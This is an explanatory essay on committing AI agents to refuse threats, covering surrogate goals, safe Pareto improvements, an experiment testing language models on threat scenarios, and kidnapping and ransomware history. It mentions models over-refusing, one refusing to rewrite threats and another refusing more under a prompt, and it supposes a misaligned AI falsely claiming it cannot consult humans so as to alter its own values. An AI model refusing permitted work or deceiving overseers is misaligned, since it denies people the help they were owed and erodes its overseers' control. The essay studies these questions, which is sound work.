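Refusing a demand takes no action, so an owner can keep the ability to stop its agent while giving up the ability to make it give in. Suppose the system that transfers computing power takes orders only from the agent, and locks itself for a year whenever somebody switches the agent off, retrains it or replaces it. The head of government could shut down a malfunctioning agent at any time, but doing so would not help her transfer computing power to the group. OpenAI's halts required only the ability to stop its agents, since the company was trying to keep them from acting.

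The lock would also block legitimate transfers for a year after every repair, so the government would be reluctant to repair the agent. The lock covers only concessions that pass through it, so the head of government could still cancel a project that the group dislikes, or let the group's members into the building.

### Giving the agent something harmless to protect

An owner needs less binding if it has less reason to overrule its agent. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposed one way to reduce that reason in 2017. A surrogate goal is a harmless thing that an owner makes its agent care about, so that threateners target it instead of what the owner values. In the example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising against a business. The business could make its agent care as much about the rival burning $100 of her own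 money as about the advertising. Threatening to burn the money is then just as likely to work, and burning it would cost her the same, so she can make that threat instead. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, the business loses nothing.

In the water supply case, the government could make its agent treat a threat to burn a pile of banknotes as if it were the threat to poison the water. The agent would have to check that the group really could poison the water, because otherwise anyone could demand computing power by threatening to burn banknotes. The group might therefore still have to seize the pumps to prove it, which would endanger the night-shift workers even if nobody was poisoned.

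Surrogate goals do little for a government that usually gives in. In the example, a government that decides case by case loses 9 on average when threatened, 8 in computing power and only 1 in hostages. If the group burned banknotes instead, the government would still lose 8. A government that always refuses loses 25, all in hostages, so it would gain far more from a surrogate goal. But the group gets nothing from that government either way, so it has no reason to switch to banknotes.

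The government could give the group a reason to prefer harmless threats to real ones by sometimes yielding to harmless threats and never to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a version in which the agent is less likely to give in to threats against what its owner really cares about. Suppose the agent yields to a random quarter of harmless threats. The group loses 0.25 on average by making a harmless threat and 3 by making a real one, so neither is worthwhile. A group that makes a threat anyway, out of stubbornness or by mistake, does better with the harmless one. The government then loses 2.5 on average instead of 25.

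A surrogate goal also changes which of the agent's decisions the owner is tempted to overrule. When the night shift is in danger, the government wants to overrule a refusal. When only the group's banknotes are in danger, it has no reason to do that, but it will want to overrule a concession, because it would be giving away computing power to save somebody else's money. Voters would probably agree. A group that expects the government to block concessions will go back to threatening the water, so the government has to commit itself to letting the agent concede.

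That commitment needs a much smaller forfeit than a refusal does. The government saves 10, the value of the computing power, by countermanding a concession, regardless of what the group could have harmed, so a forfeit slightly above 10 is enough to stop it. Holding the government to a refusal whatever the hostage is worth requires a forfeit of 40, or 490 if hostages can be worth up to 500. However, the lock that suits a refusal would ruin a surrogate goal, because a government that can stop all transfers can also stop the concession.

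Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. In another example, from a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda, two sides make the same demands as before but, if they fail to agree, abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This doesn't require either side to accept the other's idea of a fair settlement.

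The other side will agree to this arrangement only if it doesn't expect to face a tougher opponent as a result. An owner that knows it will lose nothing if negotiation fails may refuse more often, which would leave the threatener worse off. The agenda considers two conditions that would rule this out. Under participation independence, the owner's agent demands the same whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, because the agent must also demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would not join. An agent that insists on 60% of a disputed resource against everybody meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% without the prospect of a simulated war. It is still unclear which condition a threatener would insist on.

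According to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent with something at stake in the surrogate threats will not make reckless demands. So an owner that has already locked in its refusal may be too late to add a surrogate goal.

Rules that keep AI systems obedient can also stop them from adopting a surrogate goal that would benefit everyone involved. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. If a war between AI systems killed all the humans, no one could give that approval. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The exception would need its own safeguards, because a misaligned AI might falsely claim that it cannot consult anyone. The regional government can more simply approve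 the surrogate goal in advance.

### An experiment with 101 threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that a sensible agent would ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

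In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial because such a model already responds to the surrogate threat and the real one in the same way. Other models gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to real ones. The researchers suspect that models learned this from human writing, where somebody who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They wrote the long instructions described earlier, about which threats to ignore and which to give in to, partly to get more varied behaviour. An owner should therefore test how a model responds to threats before making it a delegate, because without special instructions it may refuse every threat or give in even to pointless ones.

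The researchers compared four methods. The first and simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or extra training on examples. They trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios, using examples that answered surrogate threats the way a model had answered the real ones, and tested it on the other 32. The third method used three separate requests to the model. It asked whether the scenario contained a threat by someone to burn their own money, then had the model rewrite that threat as the ordinary one, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten version. The fourth method was the same, except that they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the rewriting step.

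The three requests were separate so that the model making the decision never saw the surrogate threat. A model that knew it was facing a surrogate threat might be less willing to give in, because it could work out that no harm would come to its user. As the owner, the head of government would see the surrogate threat and could make the same deduction.

For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. This ranking was the same for every model they tested. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 did badly at the three-step method because it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the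 101 scenarios produced usable results.

A surrogate goal could also change how an agent behaves when nobody is threatening anyone. For example, it might spend its owner's money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't, which the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most situations. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

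On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method made little or no difference. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not lower GPT-4's. The researchers concluded that the three-step method was best overall. It leaves a model's other behaviour almost unchanged because the model answers as usual unless it detects a surrogate threat.

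The results come from old models. Oesterheld and colleagues did the fine-tuning in April 2024 and published the study in April 2026, when much stronger models than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were available. Newer models would probably find the instructions easier to follow, but they might also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat is harmless. The test was also simple, since each model could only give in or refuse. A real target could answer negative advertising with positive advertising of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a burning pile of money would be.

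Nobody in the experiment played a threatener choosing which threat to make. The results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe that it does and switch to the harmless one.

### Threateners who want the real hostage

Some groups will ignore the surrogate because they have never heard of it, don't understand it, or suspect that the government will stop its agent from paying. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a target could make surrogate threats slightly more effective than real ones, to compensate threateners for the risk of trying them. That only works on a group that has studied the agent's instructions, which a gang that seized a waterworks on impulse won't have done.

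How much the owner loses to a group that ignores the surrogate depends on which version of the surrogate goal the owner chose. If the agent responds to real threats as the government would have, the government is no worse off than before. If the agent always refuses real threats, to steer groups towards harmless ones, the government loses 25 to each group that ignores the surrogate. In the example, that version still beats deciding case by case if fewer than about 29% of the groups that make threats ignore the surrogate, not counting any threats it prevents. Oesterheld and colleagues see the same drawback and tested the version that treats real and surrogate threats alike, partly because it is harder to build.

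A surrogate also fails with groups that want the harm itself. The sect that considers the museum's statues idols gains nothing by burning its own banknotes, and a group that wants publicity gets much less of it from burning banknotes than from poisoning a city. One group in the example gains 3 when the government refuses and the group carries out its threat. Even if the government never yields to real threats, this group gains 1 on average by making one. A harmless threat brings it no publicity, and it loses 1 if the government refuses, so it would prefer a harmless threat only if the government yielded to such threats more than 36% of the time. But if the government yields to them more than 27% of the time, harmless threats become profitable for every ordinary group as well.

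## What happens when a refusal is tested

However firmly an owner commits to refusing, some group will probably test it, because the group doesn't know about the commitment, doesn't believe it or wants to do the harm anyway. The outcome then depends a good deal on whether the police can find the hostage.

### From the first demand to a secret deal

Dolnik (2003) argues that many of the methods negotiators use to end sieges don't work on kidnappers, because only the kidnappers know where the hostages are. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* adds that kidnappers at large can kill their hostages and disappear, whereas surrounded hostage-takers cannot. If police have surrounded the waterworks, killing Ana Ruiz would remove their main reason for not storming the building. If the group has moved her to a cellar nobody else knows about, killing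 her would lose it little more than the payment it hoped for.

The first demand may come late and may not be the real one. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay in favour of paying, reports that Islamic State made no ransom demand for its 17 hostages in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after capturing them. Most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands, according to the essay, and ask for money later. Islamic State reportedly wanted €100 million for James Foley, which the essay takes as a sign that it wasn't very interested in the money. Brian Jenkins, who has studied and advised on kidnappings since the early 1970s, explains in a RAND Corporation review, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), that terrorists may demand something they know they won't get so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. An owner that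 receives an enormous demand can't easily tell whether it is a pretext of this kind or an opening bid.

If a deadline passes and nothing happens, the owner learns that the group's deadlines mean little, so the group has a reason to do some harm when one passes. A ransomware gang can publish a few files, and a group with several hostages can kill one and keep the rest. The Harvard Crimson's *Should We Pay Ransom* (2014), a student opinion piece, recounts that Islamic State shot a Russian captive, Sergey Gorbunov, when Moscow failed to meet its demands, and told the others that the same would happen to them if their governments didn't pay. A group with one hostage can't kill him and still have someone to ransom, which is presumably why Getty's kidnappers sent an ear.

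If the owner still refuses, the group may look for someone else who will give in. Argentina's government refused the first terrorist kidnappers it faced in the early 1970s, and Jenkins describes how the kidnappers turned to companies instead. The kidnappers' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A group that got nothing from the regional government could try the company that runs the government's data centres, or a neighbouring state with spare computing power.

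When a refusal is tested, the owner can hold to it, or can partly give in while technically keeping it. In June 1985 hijackers of an American airliner in Lebanon demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. The United States promised not to retaliate against Lebanon but conceded nothing else. Israel freed some of the prisoners during the talks, claiming this was unrelated to the hijacking, and freed 700 more after the last hostages came home.

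A refusal can also break down in secret. The Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, held the British ambassador for eight months in 1971 and released him although Uruguay had freed no prisoners. People saw this as a successful refusal until 2002, when a British newspaper reported that the kidnappers had received £42,000 in a deal arranged by Chile's president, Salvador Allende. In Spain, Basque separatists released a German consul after a secret deal over six comrades who were on trial. The court sentenced the six to death, and General Franco promptly commuted the sentences.

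### Why one visible concession can cost so much

Other groups may be watching a test, which gives the owner a reason to refuse unrelated to the present hostage. Selten, who devised the kidnapping game described earlier, examined such reasons in 1978 with a story about a chain store. The chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war. The price war costs the chain more than sharing but might deter rivals in the remaining towns. Refusing a threat is like starting the price war, because it can lead to a worse outcome now but might deter later threats.

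Selten reasoned backwards from the last town. The chain has no later rivals to deter there, so it shares the market, and the twentieth rival, knowing this, opens a shop. The chain therefore gains nothing by fighting the nineteenth rival, since the twentieth will open anyway. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth rival, and so on back to the first. If the rivals are instead 20 groups threatening the regional government in turn, every group makes its threat and the government concedes every time. Each step looks correct, but hardly anyone would expect people to behave this way, and Selten called the result a paradox.

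Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight the early rivals, because fighting keeps later ones unsure which kind it is. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) similarly showed that a firm may fight one rival mainly to deter later ones.

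The payoffs in the invented water example fit this model neatly. A group gains 8 if the government concedes and loses 3 if it refuses. Suppose every hostage is worth 15 to the government, each group sees what happened to the groups before it, and δ is the chance, as the first group sees it, that the government is the kind that never yields. A group that no earlier group's threat has influenced stays away as long as

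δ > (8/11)ⁿ

where n is the number of groups left, including itself. If δ is one in ten, nobody makes a threat until only seven groups remain. If it is one in a hundred, nobody does until 14 remain, and if it is one in a thousand, until 21 remain. A tiny doubt is enough because a government that would rather concede will still refuse the early groups to keep the doubt alive. The groups know this, so they don't test it.

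One visible concession destroys a government's reputation for refusing. Only the ordinary kind of government concedes, so every later group knows it faces that kind, makes its threat and gets what it demands. Kreps and Wilson admit that they built the model so that a reputation breaks easily, and suggest that its power comes from this fragility.

The model also helps show when reputation isn't enough. A government that refuses loses the hostage instead of the 10 it would have conceded, and its reputation saves it at most 10 for each later group it deters. For a hostage worth 15, deterring one later group is enough to justify refusing. For a hostage worth 50, the government has to deter more than four, and for a city worth 500, more than 49. A regional government is unlikely to expect 49 more threats on that scale, so a reputation that protects the museum's storerooms may not protect the water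 supply.

Kreps and Wilson also suspect that choosing the right small doubt could produce almost any behaviour in such a model, and that game theory can't help in choosing it. Their result explains how a reputation for refusing could work, but not how much doubt real kidnappers feel.

A group that expects to make more threats has its own reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, each side is unsure whether the other is ordinary or stubborn, and both lose by holding out. At any moment each has a small chance of giving in, and the standoff lasts until one does or both turn out to be stubborn. An owner should therefore expect a longer and harder test, with any hostages held for longer, from Islamic State or a well-known ransomware gang than from people who plan to seize one waterworks and make no further threats.

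### Lorenz and Schleyer

On 27 February 1975, three days before an election in West Berlin, the 2 June Movement, a small far-left group, kidnapped Peter Lorenz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for mayor. It demanded the release of six prisoners, none of whom had been convicted of murder. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government agreed. One prisoner declined to go, and the other five flew to South Yemen, escorted by a former mayor of Berlin. The kidnappers released Lorenz a day later.

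Seven weeks after that, members of the Red Army Faction, a larger group with similar aims, occupied the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded 26 prisoners. Schmidt refused. The attackers shot two diplomats dead, and the siege ended when their explosives went off. They may have been planning the attack before Lorenz came home, but the larger demand fits a pattern Jenkins found in Brazil. The government there freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador soon after. Some of the five freed Germans also returned to violence. In 2012 a court convicted one of them, Verena Becker, of helping in the murder of West Germany's chief federal prosecutor in April 1977.

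On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer in Cologne, killing his driver and three police officers. Schleyer led West Germany's two main business federations. The group demanded the release of 11 prisoners, including its founders Andreas Baader and Gudrun Ensslin. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and the opposition leaders decided not to free them. Officials kept talking to the kidnappers through a lawyer in Geneva, asked for proof that Schleyer was alive, and let successive deadlines pass while the police searched. A local policeman had reported the flat where the group was holding him, but the report never reached the investigators.

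Schleyer's family tried to ransom him for $15 million, but the handover failed, partly because the press had found out about it. Then his son, a lawyer, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the government to free the prisoners. The judges ruled overnight, on 16 October. They held that the constitution obliges the state to protect every human life but lets the government decide how. They added that if the constitution fixed the response in advance, terrorists could predict how the state would react, and the state could no longer protect its citizens effectively.

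The ruling left Schmidt free to refuse, but its reasoning would count against a law that obliged him to, because the judges wanted terrorists to be uncertain how the state would respond. Owners who commit to refusing want anyone threatening them to be sure of the response.

Four Palestinian hijackers had meanwhile seized a Lufthansa airliner to support the kidnappers' demands and shot its captain. On 18 October German commandos stormed the plane in Mogadishu and rescued all the remaining hostages. Baader, Ensslin and a third prisoner killed themselves that night. A day later police found Schleyer's body in the boot of a car in Mulhouse, in eastern France. Jenkins describes the murder as retaliation for the prisoners' deaths.

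Schmidt had applied the same rule to himself, putting on record with his wife that nobody should be exchanged for them if they were kidnapped. He came to regard the Lorenz deal as a mistake. One refusal in Stockholm had evidently not convinced the Red Army Faction that the policy had changed, which is what Kreps and Wilson would have expected after a public concession.

Jenkins writes that there were no further kidnappings after Schleyer's, which seems right for West German officials. But in November 1977 members of the 2 June Movement kidnapped Walter Palmers, an Austrian textile manufacturer, in Vienna, and his family paid a ransom of about 30 million schillings. The Red Army Faction kept assassinating officials and executives for more than a decade. So the refusal probably discouraged kidnappers from making demands on the West German state, though it led to Schleyer's death and didn't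 end the violence.

### Arms for hostages

Ronald Reagan's government kept refusing concessions in public while making them in secret. In 1985, Shia militants with ties to Iran were holding several Americans in Lebanon. According to Jenkins, they wanted comrades freed from prison in Kuwait, and holding hostages also protected them from American retaliation and gave them influence in Lebanon's civil war. Reagan promised in June to make no concessions, but by August he had approved a plan to sell arms to Iran in the hope of freeing the hostages.

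Israel sent Iran 96 anti-tank missiles in August 1985, but the kidnappers freed no one. It sent 408 more in September, and they freed Benjamin Weir. In February 1986 the United States sent 1,000, and again no hostage was freed. In May Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, flew to Tehran with spare parts for anti-aircraft missiles and returned without a hostage. The kidnappers freed Lawrence Jenco in July and, after another 500 missiles, David Jacobsen in November. A Lebanese magazine then published the story of McFarlane's trip.

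Between Jenco's release and Jacobsen's, kidnappers in Beirut took three more Americans, Frank Reed, Joseph Cicippio and Edward Tracy. By then Iran had received about 2,000 missiles, and at least as many Americans were in captivity as before the last two releases. Jenkins calls the captives a "bank account" of hostages. The last American, Terry Anderson, was not released until December 1991.

Secrecy couldn't hide the concessions from the kidnappers and their patrons in Tehran, the people most likely to take more hostages. Secrecy also attracted swindlers. While advising the Catholic relief agency that employed Jenco, and later the Church of England, Jenkins met a series of con men who claimed to be in contact with the kidnappers. Two of them got a down payment from the Church of England.

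The government also paid separately for each hostage, so the kidnappers always had a reason to keep some of them. A regional government that handed over some computing power for each night-shift worker released would give the group at the waterworks the same incentive.

### The British Library

In October 2023 a ransomware gang called Rhysida broke into the computers of the British Library, the United Kingdom's national library. It copied about 600 gigabytes of files, then locked or wiped many of the servers. In November it put the files up for auction online, with images of staff documents as a sample, a starting price of 20 bitcoin (about £600,000) and a one-week deadline. The library did not pay, and in its March 2024 review of the attack it said it had not engaged with the gang. Rhysida published most of the files, including personal details of staff and readers.

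The library's main catalogue was offline until 15 January 2024, when a version came back that readers could search but not use to order books online. The national database of doctoral theses was still unavailable more than a year after the attack. The Financial Times reported that the library expected to spend £6–7 million on recovery, about 40% of its reserves and at least ten times the ransom demanded.

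That comparison makes refusing look more expensive than it was, because paying would not have avoided most of the cost. According to the review, the gang had destroyed servers to hamper recovery and hide its tracks. The library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working system to restore them to, and much of its old software couldn't run on a secure new one. Paying could have bought some decryption keys and a criminal's promise not to publish. In terms of the water example, this was like a concession that would improve the hostage's chances by only a few percentage points, and such a threat is fairly easy to refuse.

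Refusing was also easier because nobody's life depended on the catalogue, and the manuscripts were safe on their shelves. Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, faced a harder choice in June 2024, when a gang locked its systems and reportedly demanded $50 million. Hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations, and one hospital later said a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis says it didn't pay.

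The library's review also warned gangs directly that British public institutions don't pay, but there is little sign that the gangs listened. Rhysida had claimed an attack on a private London hospital within weeks of attacking the library, and other gangs have kept attacking British public bodies since.

### What the kidnapping figures show

Individual cases can't settle whether refusing deters threats, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied records of politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They estimated how often terrorists kidnapped people from three groups of countries, and how that rate changed after terrorists had won concessions. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and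 estimates from the data when that rate shifted.

They found that terrorists' negotiating successes led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26–57% more over the whole period. In a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner 2016), Sandler said that each time a government gets one person back by giving in, terrorists take approximately one more.

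Jenkins gives the study's figures on how often somebody made a concession.

| Hostages from | Cases with a concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The gap between refusers and payers is about 13 percentage points in the later period, which is smaller than their reputations suggest. Terrorists may win more concessions when and where governments are weak, and would kidnap more people there anyway, so some of the increase in kidnappings may not come from the concessions.

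*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington think tank New America, reached a different conclusion. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage, based on 1,185 cases from public sources of Westerners held by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most hostages, 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and the United Kingdom with 137. Per million inhabitants, that is about 0.7 for the United States, 2.5 for Italy, and just over 2 for France and the United Kingdom. Americans look safer by that measure, but Britain also refuses to pay and does no better than France. The right measure would be the number of hostages relative to how many of each country's citizens are in dangerous places, but nobody has a reliable count of those citizens.

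New America found that, among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four of its American captives there died. France moved towards refusing in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database came after that, though some of those deaths resulted from rescue attempts, which France also made more often.

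Policy can't explain the whole difference, because jihadists have other reasons to kill Americans. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study, which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. He thinks the groups' hostility towards the United States was a major factor.

Jenkins's own review covers 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. That is about eight a year, too few to support strong conclusions. If a new policy cut the rate from eight a year to six and nothing else changed, researchers would typically need about 14 years of records from before the change and 14 from after it to distinguish the drop from chance. In 118 of the cases, nobody knows who the kidnappers were.

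Jenkins's colleagues at RAND compared governments in the 1970s and found little connection between their policies and later kidnappings. Brazil conceded and Uruguay refused, and kidnappings declined in both after the security forces destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. In the United States, families have long paid ransoms to ordinary criminals, but the police catch nearly all the kidnappers, so the crime is rare. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than refusing them. He also thinks there is stronger evidence that conceding encourages kidnappers than that refusing deters them, though he admits he is "on soft ground" here.

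### Paying little, and paying less often

Companies that insure people against kidnapping pay ransoms but try to keep them small. Anja Shortland, an economist who studies the business, argues in *The Price of a Life* that a very large ransom can set off a cycle of more kidnappings, worse treatment of hostages and higher demands. Kidnappers let a hostage go only when they think they have got all the money there is, so the insurers' negotiators have the family send distressing signals that its funds have run out. Relatives often suspect the negotiator of risking the hostage to save the insurer's money. Shortland thinks they are mistaken, but says managing their distrust is as important as managing the kidnappers.

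Unlike a family, an insurer deals with kidnappers repeatedly, so it has the same reason as the chain store to care about precedents. In the water example, if an owner always paid but never more than 2, the group would be no better off than if it had stayed at home. An insurer covering many AI owners could try to hold demands down in the same way. It would find it harder than a kidnap insurer to claim that its client had nothing left to pay, because a group can estimate the size of a data centre from the outside.

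Ransomware offers the best evidence of what happens when many victims start refusing independently. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs for their victims, reported that about 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups and growing doubt that gangs delete stolen data probably explain much of the drop. Refusals have reduced the gangs' total income far more clearly than the number of attacks, and gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2025 than in 2024. If an attack costs a gang a hundredth of the average ransom, the gang can stay in business when only one victim in a hundred pays.

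### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues asked whether concessions are followed by more kidnappings than there would have been otherwise, while New America asked whether countries that refuse lose fewer people to kidnappers than countries that pay. These are different questions, so both studies can be right. Sandler told Horner that terrorists will choose Americans first whatever the US government does, but would take them even more often if it paid.

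The West Point researchers also concluded that jihadists mostly kidnapped people opportunistically. If kidnappers don't choose by nationality, a French ransom endangers both Britons and French people, and a British refusal protects both slightly. Comparing the two countries' kidnapping rates would then show no difference, even if every ransom led to more kidnappings.

Researchers also have to rely on what becomes public. No database includes the cases where a gang considered taking an American and chose someone else, though these would best support a refusal. Secret payments have the opposite effect, making refusals look more successful than they were. Before 2002, researchers would have counted the British ambassador's release in Uruguay as a success for refusing. When Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis from al-Qaeda's Syrian branch in 2014, everyone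 involved denied that anybody had paid, and researchers must either believe them or guess.

A rough calculation can combine the two sets of results, at least for hostages of jihadist groups. Suppose a government that refuses has 100 citizens taken, and 75 of them don't go free, as with the Americans in New America's data. If it had conceded, kidnappers would have taken 187, on the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues. If 19% of those didn't go free, as with EU citizens, about 36 people would have been lost. Conceding therefore loses fewer hostages, even on the estimate most favourable to refusing.

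The answer changes if jihadists would have killed or kept many of the Americans whatever their government did. If more than about 40% of American hostages would not have gone free even under a policy of paying, refusing loses fewer hostages, even before counting the 87 extra captives who eventually come home or the people killed with the ransom money.
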